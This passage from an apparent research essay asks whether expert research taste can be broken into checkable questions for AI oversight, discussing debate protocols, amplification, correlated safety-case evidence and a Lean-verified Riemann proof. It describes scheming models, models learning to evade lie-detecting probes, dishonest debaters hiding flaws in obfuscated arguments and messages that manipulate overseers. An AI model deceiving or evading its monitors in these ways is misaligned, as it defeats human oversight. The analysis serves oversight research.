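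Collins also counts building a machine that can do a task as a way of making knowledge explicit. This is too broad for oversight, because a model trained to reproduce an expert's verdicts may be just as hard to check as the expert.

Critics had called the tacit powers Polanyi described psychological rather than logical. He replied that perception can be mistaken but is often right, so it should count as a kind of inference even though nobody can write out the steps. This is a good reason to treat an expert's impression as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the expert learned under conditions that make intuition trustworthy, and someone must be able to find out when the impression was wrong.

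Success was easy to judge for a TEA laser, because the laser either worked or didn't. Collins calls a harder case the experimenters' regress. When scientists disagree about what a good experiment should find, they can't use the result to decide who did the experiment properly, and they can't settle the result until they know who did. Conceptual alignment research often has this problem. We would like to identify people with good taste from which research directions turned out well, but we may need good taste to tell which ones did.

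Premise (3) requires more than the claim that taste is hard to put into words. Even if nobody could ever put it into words, there might be an independent way to check the verdict, so the premise also has to rule that out. If researchers just haven't written their reasons down, they can do so. If the words are useful only to trained people, then trained people can answer the subquestions, and premise (3) is false as stated. The narrower claim that people without the training can't do the checking survives, and it would still be a serious problem for the plan because senior alignment researchers are already in short supply.

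## What it takes to break a judgment into checkable questions

Having trained people to answer the subquestions does not help if they are the wrong subquestions. To break up a judgment successfully, an overseer has to meet three conditions:

1. Each subquestion is easier to judge correctly than the original question.
2. Together, the subquestions cover everything that could change the answer.
3. The overseer knows how to combine the answers into an answer to the original question.

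A list of questions can easily meet one of these conditions by failing another. A reviewer could check a proposal's budget, sample size and references without much trouble and still not know whether the idea is any good. Adding "Is it a good idea?" to the list would cover everything, but that question is as hard as the one the reviewer started with. Kuhn's astronomers could have agreed on how accurate and how simple each system was, yet failed condition (3) because they didn't know how much simplicity makes up for a loss of accuracy.

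### A lie detector for large models

Suppose a team has built a lie detector that works on small AI models and wants funding to try it on large ones. The detector is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it answers. The team told small models to lie on some questions and answer others truthfully, then trained the probe to distinguish the lies from the truthful answers. To use it on a model a hundred times larger, they plan to translate the large model's internal numbers into a form the probe can read. An overseer has to judge whether this will work, and might break the question up as follows.

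- Does the probe detect lies in the small models?
  - On new questions, does it flag at least 95% of the lies and at most 1% of the truthful answers? (crisp)
  - When a small model lied, did it know the right answer? (crisp, more or less)
- Does the probe still work as models get larger?
  - Does its accuracy hold up across the sizes the team has tested? (crisp)
  - Should we expect the same from a model a hundred times larger? (fuzzy)
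- Do the lies in the experiment resemble the lies we worry about?
  - Do they include lies that nobody told the model to tell? (crisp)
  - Would a large model that lies to reach some goal of its own look similar inside? (fuzzy)

Someone with no feel for alignment research could answer the four crisp questions from the team's records. They could even answer the one about what the model knew, because the team can ask the model the same question without telling it to lie.

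Most of the difficulty is in the two fuzzy questions. Suppose the probe was right 90%, 93% and 95% of the time on three sizes of small model. One researcher might expect it to do at least as well on the large model. Another might expect the large model to handle lies differently, because it keeps better track of what its listener believes. The overseer could split the question again by asking whether other probes stayed accurate after a similar jump in size. Somebody can look that up, but will still have to judge whether those probes were similar enough to this one.

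The tree is also incomplete. A researcher who has seen a few probes fail might notice that most of the lies were odd sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", while most of the truthful answers were ordinary ones. The probe may have learned to detect odd sentences. None of the six questions covers this possibility. Thinking of it takes research taste, but checking it takes hardly any, because the team can have a model state true but surprising facts and see whether the probe flags them.

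The same researcher might ask what the developers plan to do with the probe. If they penalize the large model whenever the probe flags an answer, the model may learn to lie in ways the probe misses.

A more serious omission would be failing to ask whether the framing is confused. All six questions assume that deception involves lies, but a capable model could mislead people using only true statements. The probe might then pass every check and still be of little use. The overseer would be like the physicists who carefully tried to measure the Earth's speed through the aether, which does not exist.

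Condition (2) is therefore hard to check. The overseer could add the question "Have we left anything out?", but answering it takes the same taste as answering the original question. Debate has an advantage over a fixed list of questions, because the opposing AI can win by pointing out an omission, and it may know of more failed probes than the overseer does. Debate only helps with omissions that the opposing AI can think of and the judge can recognize as important.

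### Subquestions that still need judgment

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that existing scalable oversight schemes fail conditions (1) and (3) when the large question is whether the next AI agent is safe.

Their argument about condition (1) starts from an assumption behind amplification, debate and similar schemes, that one person can answer each subquestion clearly and correctly. They doubt this for subquestions about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have some fault so that they can study it. For example, researchers might train a model to hide a goal and show that their audit uncovers it. Before anyone can use this result in a safety assessment, someone has to decide how relevant it is to a stronger agent that nobody trained to hide anything. Experts may disagree about that, and they can't settle it by checking a log.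 If the overseer misjudges the relevance, every safety assessment that relies on the experiment may be wrong too, even if the experiment itself was flawless.

Developers could instead try to improve the judges by selecting and training them more carefully, building tools that direct them to the important decisions, or using structured deliberation such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to fall short, because human judgment has limits that better procedures can't remove.

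They still accept that decomposition helps when the subquestions are easier to judge than the original question. All six questions about the lie detector probably are easier, if only because each is narrower than the question of whether the probe will work.

The concession may be too generous, because small errors add up. Suppose the probe would work, so the right answer to all six questions is favorable, and the overseer gets each answer right 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the overseer will get all six right only 74% of the time. An expert who judged the whole proposal and was right 75% of the time would do slightly better, even though each of the six questions was much easier than the expert's.

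Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to study how much decomposition helps. Researchers could choose tasks that specialists judge well and non-specialists judge badly, then see how close non-specialists get to the specialists when they use decomposition. Or they could use finished research projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ends. Both methods need questions with known answers. Success would be encouraging, but people would still have to make another fuzzy judgment about how well it carries over to conceptual questions that nobody has been able to settle.

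### Ten papers that agree

Condition (3) is easy to meet in ordinary debate, where the smaller claims are supposed to imply the larger one. It is harder to meet in a safety assessment because the answers are probabilities and the evidence behind them overlaps. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an assessment can therefore go badly wrong even if every paper it relies on is correct.

They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Some made-up numbers show how much can depend on the way an overseer combines them. Suppose the probability of scheming was 20% before anyone read the papers, so the odds were 1 to 4. Suppose also that each study was certain to come out favorably if the agent is not scheming, and had a 50% chance of doing so if it is. Each favorable result then halves the odds of scheming. If the ten papers are independent, the odds end up at

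$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{1}{2^{10}}=\frac{1}{4096}$$

which is a probability of about 0.02%.

Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption, perhaps that a particular theory of how AI agents behave is right. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and in that case all ten studies would have come out favorably whether or not the agent was scheming. The odds are now

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\left(0.9\times\frac{1}{2^{10}}+0.1\right)\approx 0.025$$

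and the probability of scheming is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false, so further papers of the same kind hardly reduce it. A hundred of them would leave it at 2.4%.

The result also depends on details that an overseer might not think to collect. Suppose each study had an 80% chance of a favorable result if the agent is not scheming, and a 40% chance if it is. Each paper still favors "not scheming" by two to one, so an overseer who treats them as independent still gets 0.02%. But ten favorable results out of ten would be surprising even for a safe agent, unless the assumption is false and the studies were bound to come out favorable. The probability of scheming is then about 11%. The correct answer to every subquestion of the form "How strongly does this paper favor 'not scheming'?" is the same as before,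 but the risk is more than four times higher than before.

Once somebody identifies the shared assumption, the overseer can add a subquestion about it. However, Bowkis and colleagues expect many connections between papers to go unnoticed. AI researchers with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes, human reviewers may have the same biases, and whole fields use the same methods.

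Comparing papers two at a time would not reveal every connection. If you toss two coins and note whether they match, knowing any one of the three facts doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing any two lets you work out the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If an agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at the same time.

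An overseer could shrink the problem by having an agent pick a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, which engineers use in safety cases to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These should help with the dependencies people know about. Suspecting an assumption that everybody in a field shares is more like spotting a confused framing, which is part of research taste.

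### Flaws that nobody can find

A different problem arises when an argument contains a single mistake that the judge would recognize immediately if shown it, but nobody knows where it is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions in which the debaters and judges were human. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which both debaters knew was wrong although neither could find the mistake.

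To build one, the dishonest debater picks a statement that would support their answer and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They then claim that the statement is true and that it implies their answer. If the answer is wrong, at least one of these claims is false, but the opponent can only guess which. The dishonest debater then supports each claim with two more in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, and perhaps only one of them is false. A judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it. The honest debater can only say that each claim has a small chance of being false and that there must be a mistake somewhere.

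The clearest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater says it has none, and supports this by claiming that there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these two claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one, round after round, could work out the factors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

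Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool anyone, since a judge could learn that searching for factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the quick test. The physics debates worried them more, because the honest arguments looked much like the dishonest ones. Two honest arguments they wrote out already had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree complete. At the ends of the branches, the two sides disagreed at most about whether a claim was nearly certain or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

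Their explanation has a lot to do with tacit knowledge. They think experts are justified in being 90% confident of many more things than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. An expert reasons with concepts they trust partly from experience. To convince a layperson, they have to replace these concepts with a long series of elementary steps, and the expert may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in that series. For example, an experienced researcher might be sure that the lie detector will fail because it resembles several that failed. If a debater defends it with a thousand small claims, the researcher may not know which to attack.

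This supports a version of premise (3). People can break the expert's judgment into steps that a layperson can check, but those steps don't capture the expert's sense of where mistakes are likely. Barnes and Christiano think amplification has the same weakness. They conclude that we can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws.

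### Arguments that survive a few errors

Debaters could avoid the problem by writing out the whole argument in advance, in steps that a human can judge, but for hard questions this may take far too long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the opponent an easier job than finding the flaw. One AI, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim where it thinks the estimator is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. The prover gains more the further off the estimate was, but loses if it got the direction wrong.

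Suppose there are ten subclaims and exactly one is false, but neither AI can tell which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, the error shrinks to about one point in the next round. The prover therefore gains very little from a flaw it can't locate.

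Honest provers need some protection too, because a dishonest estimator could cast a little doubt on every subclaim and so make a true claim look doubtful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee that an honest prover wins only if its argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

$$P(\text{the main claim comes out wrong})\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

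however the errors are related to one another. They illustrate this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 66 out of 99 studies say so, 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. That is about a quarter of the 66, so $\rho$ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 say so, one mistake is enough, and $\rho$ is 50. If an argument needs every subclaim to be true, $\rho$ equals the number of subclaims. The lie detector tree is like this if the overseer insists on a favorable answer to all six questions.

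A dishonest prover still loses on average if its argument is unstable, so the drawback of instability is that overseers reject some sound arguments. The main theorem in the paper's first version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers, now co-authors of the paper, found and corrected the mistake.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since simplified the rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. After the prover splits a claim, the opponent either wins by showing that the split is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim to debate further. Suppose a prover claims that 66 of 99 papers support some conclusion when most of the 99 do not. At least 17 of the 66 claims are then false, so an opponent who picks one at random will hit a false one about a quarter of the time. After three rounds of this kind, the chance of ending on a false claim is about 1 in 64, so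 roughly 190 repetitions would expose the prover with 95% probability. The full tree would contain almost a million claims at its lowest level.

Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whereas the earlier protocol guaranteed good results only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only people's answers, and no information about how they reach them. To handle more sensitive arguments, researchers would have to use some structure in human judgment.

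Both protocols assume conditions (1) and (3). Everyone has to agree at the start on how the answers combine, for instance by majority vote, and the proofs treat the judge's final answer as the truth. The protocols therefore defend well against obfuscated arguments but poorly against shared assumptions. If all 66 papers rely on the same false assumption, every paper the opponent picks will be flawed, but a judge who also believes the assumption will not see the flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from UK AISI, where Bowkis and colleagues work, accordingly lists good human input as a requirement separate from solving obfuscated arguments.

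The estimator in the 2025 protocol gives a probability for every combination of answers, so it can represent a connection between two answers. This partly answers the objection about correlated evidence. But ten subclaims already have 1,024 combinations, so the method only works for a few subclaims at a time, and neither AI can account for a connection it hasn't identified.

How much this helps with research taste depends on how often people can find stable arguments for what experts know. Brown-Cohen and Irving write in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence. They leave open how often there is enough, and whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent. Barnes replied that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020, though the honest debaters in those experiments might have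 done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that arguments fall into two groups. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, but a computer can check them. Empirical claims can rest on many studies, so a few errors do little harm. Conceptual research may not fit into either group, because its arguments often depend on every step, as proofs do, but people have to judge each step.

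Training AI systems to debate in this way has also proved difficult. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and in a sample debate they stayed close to 50% even though the estimator could read the passage. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, which violates condition (2). The models had at most 8 billion parameters and the debates were short, so stronger models might do much better. Guan and Hou did not test whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments.

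In another reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's coauthors, suggested a test that comes closer to research taste. Two debaters see a proof from a textbook, and a judge who can't see it has to decide whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural or clear. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like here. An expert could probably give several reasons for finding one proof more natural, but if they all come from the same years of reading proofs, they may be little better as evidence than a single reason.

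## Whether many small judgments can reproduce an expert's intuition

Christiano debated premise (3) with several critics of amplification, mostly online in 2018. He agreed that breaking up a task can destroy a tacit skill, but argued that amplification might work anyway.

### Ramanujan and the translator

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, illustrated the critics' doubt with a story about the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Asked how he had immediately solved a hard problem, Ramanujan said he saw that the answer should be a continued fraction and asked himself which one, and the answer came to him. Shah said this does not sound very decomposable, and that such flashes of intuition would be the hard cases for factored cognition.

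In the usual version of the story, the problem was a magazine puzzle. The houses on a street have the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and the street has between 50 and 500 houses. If the house is number $x$ and there are $n$ houses, then

$$x^2=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

Ramanujan's continued fraction gives the solutions for streets of every length. The continued fraction for $\sqrt{2}$ produces a series of approximations, including 577/408. Halving 408 gives house 204, and subtracting 1 from 577 and halving the result gives a street of 288 houses.

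People without mathematical talent could also have found this answer. An organizer could give each of 451 helpers one street length and ask whether $n(n+1)/2$ is a perfect square. Only the helper with 288 would say yes. The group would have solved the puzzle without Ramanujan's insight, but nobody in it would know that some longer streets also have solutions.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, proposed a harder case. Someone who learned French from thousands of examples stores the skill in the connections between their brain cells and can use it only by reading French, so they have no list of rules to give to helpers. In "L'avocat est mûr", for example, the noun can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and the adjective can mean "mature" or "ripe". A fluent reader who knows that the speaker is making lunch will think of a ripe avocado without noticing the ambiguity. Helpers who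 each see one word can only report its two meanings. Wei Dai added that people who know a language poorly often don't realize that a sentence is ambiguous, so they wouldn't know to ask.

Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* accepts this example but proposes to break tasks up anyway, even though translations would get worse because no helper would read a whole sentence. After enough rounds, the system might retain no knowledge of French and could only suggest looking in a dictionary. So premise (3) is true of at least one skill, if breaking up a judgment means breaking up the way people reach it.

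### Why the pieces have to be so small

Giving each helper the whole sentence would avoid the problem. William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, explained why Christiano didn't want to do this by distinguishing two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer reads a task in ordinary language, works on it for between 15 minutes and a day, and delegates parts of it. A low-bandwidth overseer can respond only to messages from a limited set and passes everything else along unread. Saunders thought people could easily find amplification plausible because they were imagining high-bandwidth overseers, while Christiano mainly hoped to use low-bandwidth ones.

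Christiano's reason was security. Some message might make a helper stop cooperating, perhaps a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding copies of the same person doesn't help, because they would all fall for the same argument. But if the messages are simple enough, people can test them in advance. Someone who tests one every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 in a working year, and a team that deliberately looks for dangerous messages could test the equivalent of many more. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that $10^8$ random messages would contain no attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$. Saunders estimated that $10^8$ messages are enough to cover every two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and $10^{30}$ are enough for phrases of about seven words.

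Christiano also tried to say when a subquestion is simpler than the question it came from. He defined the complexity of a question $Q$ as

$$k(Q)=-\log\mu(Q)$$

where $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that a person making up questions at random would produce it. Half the time, this person makes up a larger question and then picks one of its $N$ subquestions. A subquestion therefore counts as simpler if someone who sees only the subquestion has at most a $1/(2N)$ chance of guessing the original. For example, "When did this happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or from one about the effects of the Spanish flu. With 16 subquestions the limit is 1/32, so each must leave out about five bits of information about the original.

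Christiano was sure this definition wasn't quite right, but it shows why security and tacit skill are hard to combine. The helpers are safe because they can't tell what larger question they are working on, but Wei Dai's translator needs to see the whole, as does a person recognizing a face in Polanyi's examples.

Saunders noted that a table of prepared answers could replace a low-bandwidth overseer, since the set of possible messages is finite. On this version of the plan, people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and AI systems would learn that explicit method rather than learn to reason by copying people. Working out such a method would be hard if research taste is largely tacit.

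In high-bandwidth oversight, someone who reads a two-page proposal for an hour can use most of what they know. Saunders thought such oversight might serve as a medium-term solution for limited tasks. The translator example is therefore a weaker objection to plans in which experienced researchers each review a sizable piece of work. But those plans protect less against manipulation and take more of the researchers' time.

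### Whether one mind has to hold the problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how imaginary helpers who each live for one day could discover something that takes longer than a day to understand. The helpers know arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by evening. He challenged Christiano to explain how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

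The method uses information about curvature, meaning how the slope of the network's error changes as its parameters change. A network with a million parameters has a trillion of these second derivatives, which together form a table called the Hessian. Writing them all out is impractical, but the method only needs to know what the table does to one direction $v$ at a time. Two ordinary slope calculations are enough to estimate that:

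$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla E(\theta+\epsilon v)-\nabla E(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $E$ is the error, $\theta$ the parameters and $\epsilon$ a small number. Yudkowsky chose this example because it has no everyday counterpart. Acceleration can give a beginner some idea of a second derivative, but he knew of no comparison that would let a beginner design something with Hessian-free optimization. He suspected that the helpers could succeed only by carrying out the steps of a smarter program, like a dog trained to operate a computer. Their good intentions would then be no protection, because none of them would understand what the program was doing.

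Christiano replied that he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. He hoped to settle the disagreement with experiments on simpler tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

Part of the disagreement is about how long it takes to catch up. One commenter compared the helpers to alchemists, who had to absorb their predecessors' work before adding to it. If a helper has a week and catching up takes a day or two, most of the week is left for new work. Another commenter thought that catching up might take the whole week, so each helper would run out of time just as they became useful. On this view, creative science has "wide" state, meaning that a researcher keeps in mind what they are trying now, what they tried before and what they concluded from it, and no short summary can replace these because they all affect one another.

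Christiano's answer was to spread the state over many people. One helper could track condition A and another condition B, while a third works with "the theory that satisfies both". If one branch depends on another, helpers can redo the other as a subquestion. This wastes an enormous amount of effort, but nobody would run the full tree, since training compresses it into a model. He asked for an example of scientific understanding that people could not spread out this way.

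Research taste may be one. In the lie detector example, the proposal reminded the experienced researcher of probes that had failed, and they noticed without being asked that most of the lies were odd sentences. A commenter on Rafael Harth's essays about factored cognition described understanding similarly. Someone may sit silently through a meeting and speak up only when a colleague suggests an idea that they themselves tried last week. Under factored cognition, the commenter wrote, people present a report and leave the room. Every helper could be asked about every proposal, but each would have to see enough of the proposal to be reminded of anything.

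Harth argued that some undivided step remains in every scheme. In debate a judge has to assess the last claim, and in amplification someone has to solve a problem using the answers to its subquestions. Harth thought ordinary people take such steps too. Most people can't observe how they get 40 from 5 × 8, and we call a result intuitive only when we can't explain it afterward. Harth borrowed the word "primitives" for steps a person can do in one go. Most people have one for catching a ball, a chess professional has many for judging positions, and Ramanujan apparently had one for puzzles about houses. Primitives usually take talent and long experience to develop, so helpers with a few minutes each can't acquire many. A scheme that hires experts starts with better primitives, but it can't add much to them.

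If Harth is right, some undivided human judgment will always remain, which is part of what conclusion (5) claims. But that judgment might be as easy as looking at one pixel, even when the original question calls for a skill people can't explain, such as recognizing a cat. Christiano played a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One debater calls it a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends the claim about the ears by describing two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily.

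### Christiano's replies, applied to taste

Christiano would replace insight like Ramanujan's with search. Helpers could try a great many candidate solutions, perhaps drawn from the kinds of ideas people tend to have, as long as they can break up the work of evaluating them. He saw a danger that a large search may find a candidate that fools the evaluators instead of solving the problem. But evaluators can put far more work into checking a candidate than the search put into finding it.

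Searching through many candidates does little to replace taste in finding promising problems or significant results, because evaluating the candidates takes taste. AI systems can already propose thousands of research problems, but someone still has to judge which are promising.

Search is more useful against confused framings. Physicists in 1880 could in principle have listed the assumptions behind the aether and asked what would follow from dropping each one. Others could then have checked the consequences, since the argument for dropping absolute rest can be made explicit, as Einstein later showed. The hard part would have been listing absolute rest at all, since people rarely list an assumption that nobody doubts.

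For skills like translation, Christiano proposed that the overseer relearn the skill. The overseer would need to know how to learn from evidence, including French texts and the advice of French speakers, but wouldn't need to know French already. The proposal depends on whether people who had never trained for a task would still be "universal", meaning that large enough groups of them could become arbitrarily capable. Christiano left this open, and accepted that such a group would fail at some problems that individual experts can solve.

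French is a favorable case because there is a huge amount of French to learn from. Research taste leaves a much poorer record, which includes little about the problems people passed over and few examples of framings recognized as confused. Alignment research also has a short history. A system might still learn more than any one researcher, because it could pool the experience of thousands.

Wei Dai saw a further difficulty in learning from experts. If an AI system asks them large questions, it may mislead them with its arguments and then learn from their mistaken answers. If it asks only small questions, it will miss the knowledge they can use only when they see the whole problem. Even if relearning gave an AI system good taste, the overseer might still have no way to check it.

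Yudkowsky had once offered calculus as an example of understanding that can't be divided among many people. Christiano's third reply was that helpers can easily divide up anything people can formalize, and that intuition is only a faster way to reach conclusions they could also reach by formal steps. This seems right for calculus, and for the formula for Hessian-free optimization once somebody has found it.

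Parts of research taste can be made formal too. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory. Anyone can list those theorems to get some measure of how significant a proof of the hypothesis would be. The formula for a project's value is also formal, but someone still has to judge the probabilities in it. Formalization helps least with confused framings, because people can state a confused question precisely, as physicists did when they asked about the Earth's speed through the aether.

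### A proof checked line by line

The examples from Shah, Wei Dai and Yudkowsky are all about how people reach an answer. Overseers have an easier task if they only need to check an answer. Anyone can confirm in a few minutes that house 204 is correct, even though how Ramanujan found it remains mysterious. Engineers can test Hessian-free optimization by training a network with it. Translation is different, because the checker also needs to read whole sentences in both languages. So premise (3) looks strong for translation and weak for the house puzzle.

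The largest example of this difference is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero and has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument.

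Taste played a large part in finding the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In a statement quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), Alpöge wrote, "I guided us to the right situation", and said that Claude then went far ahead of him. He had hoped to work on the problem since he was a student, and had tried to learn every tool that might help.

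People could check the result without sharing this background or even following the argument. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel does the checking. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

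Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran several of these checks on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules of the proof, which average about 100 lines each, passed. One independent kernel checked the whole proof in under half an hour.

A proof-checking kernel such as Lean's is close to an ideal low-bandwidth overseer. It checks one small step at a time without using any intuition about number theory, and no argument can manipulate it into sabotage. Lean also meets the three conditions for breaking up a judgment. Each step is easy to check, and the rules of logic guarantee that the steps leave nothing out and combine into the theorem.

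People still had to check that the statement at the top of the file was the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean can confirm only that the code proves that statement. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the statement was already part of Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in Lean and in number theory had carefully vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The process still needed the undivided judgment that Harth expects in every scheme, but only for one short definition instead of 17 million lines.

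Mathematicians have good reason to want such checks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. The post also warns that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, partly because Lean itself has had bugs.

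Checking an AI system's research is also harder than checking a proof because it is difficult to rule out unwanted side effects. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a program for solving Rubik's Cube. Testing that the program solves the cube is easy, but showing that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send radio signals, is much harder. The people who checked the Riemann proof dealt with a version of this problem by running the checks on an inert copy, where malicious code in the original files could not interfere. They did not have to consider later side effects of the theorem itself, whereas a new method for training AI models could pass every test of honesty and still have a harmful effect that nobody tested for. Christiano agreed that this was a hard problem but hoped that a more capable overseer with access to the AI's internal reasoning could recognize such effects.

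### Looking for a Lean for promising problems

Lean verified Alpöge's proof, but a year earlier it could not have identified Stepanov's argument as a promising place to start.

Other experts had judged the prospects differently. Hot Air reports that most top experts spent little time on the Riemann hypothesis because they saw no obvious way to prove it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof around 2050. Skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a list of famous open questions, by the end of the year. One surprise doesn't show that these were bad forecasts, and the tools were changing quickly. A number theorist who avoided the problem in 2020 may have been right to do so, but no one could calculate in October 2026 whether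 the experts were still right.

The checks also did not settle how significant the proof is. Mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expected a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, as Tao said in March. Four days after the release, Williams wrote that it was still impossible to say whether the proof contained ideas of that kind. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medalist, said no human fully understands the proof yet.

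In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Dwarkesh Patel suggests that coming up with interesting problems might be a next benchmark for AI. Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, doubts that anyone could turn this into a benchmark. A company can announce that its model has disproved a conjecture, but announcing that it has thought of a really good one would mean little. He expects the evidence to come from mathematicians gradually changing how they talk about AI, for instance by reporting that a model helped them decide what to work on. Patel adds that a benchmark and a training environment are basically the same thing. If he is right, the lack of a benchmark for taste also makes it hard to train.

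Their main example is the search for a formula to solve equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists, and a few years later Évariste Galois reached the same conclusion in a way that led to group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Patel estimates that it took about a hundred years to verify that group theory was the more productive idea, because much of its value came from later uses in physics and cryptography. Experts at the time rejected the papers Galois submitted, which Sanderson admits were incomplete and not very coherent.

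Joseph-Louis Lagrange had started this line of work about fifty years before Abel, without solving the problem at all. He noticed that symmetry explained why the known formulas worked. For example, swapping the letters in $ab+cd$ in every possible way gives only three different expressions:

$$ab+cd,\qquad ac+bd,\qquad ad+bc$$

This makes it possible to reduce a fourth-degree equation to a third-degree one. To extend the method to the fifth degree, Lagrange needed an expression in five letters that takes only three or four values, but no such expression exists.

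Suppose a reviewer in Lagrange's time wanted to know whether symmetry was a promising subject. They could have confirmed that it explained the known formulas and that it led to a new question simple enough to explain to a child. Both facts were good evidence, and different people could have checked them separately. But the reviewer would still have had to weigh symmetry against other work, at a time when most mathematicians cared more about applications to physics. They could not have learned how useful group theory would become by answering any smaller question available then.

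It is often easier to check that a problem is unpromising than that it is promising. A colleague may know that somebody has already solved it, or an afternoon's experiment may show that the effect to be explained doesn't exist. Small checks like these can remove many bad proposals without anyone judging each proposal as a whole, but they help much less in choosing among the rest.

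## Evidence from psychology on judging by separate criteria

Small checks can remove bad proposals, but somebody still has to choose among the rest by weighing several merits against one another. Psychologists have compared two ways of doing this. In holistic judgment, an expert considers all the information and forms an overall view. In mechanical judgment, people rate or measure separate features, and a fixed rule combines the numbers. Mechanical judgment usually does at least as well as holistic judgment, which is evidence against premise (3)'s implication that breaking up an expert's judgment always spoils it.

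### Experts against formulas

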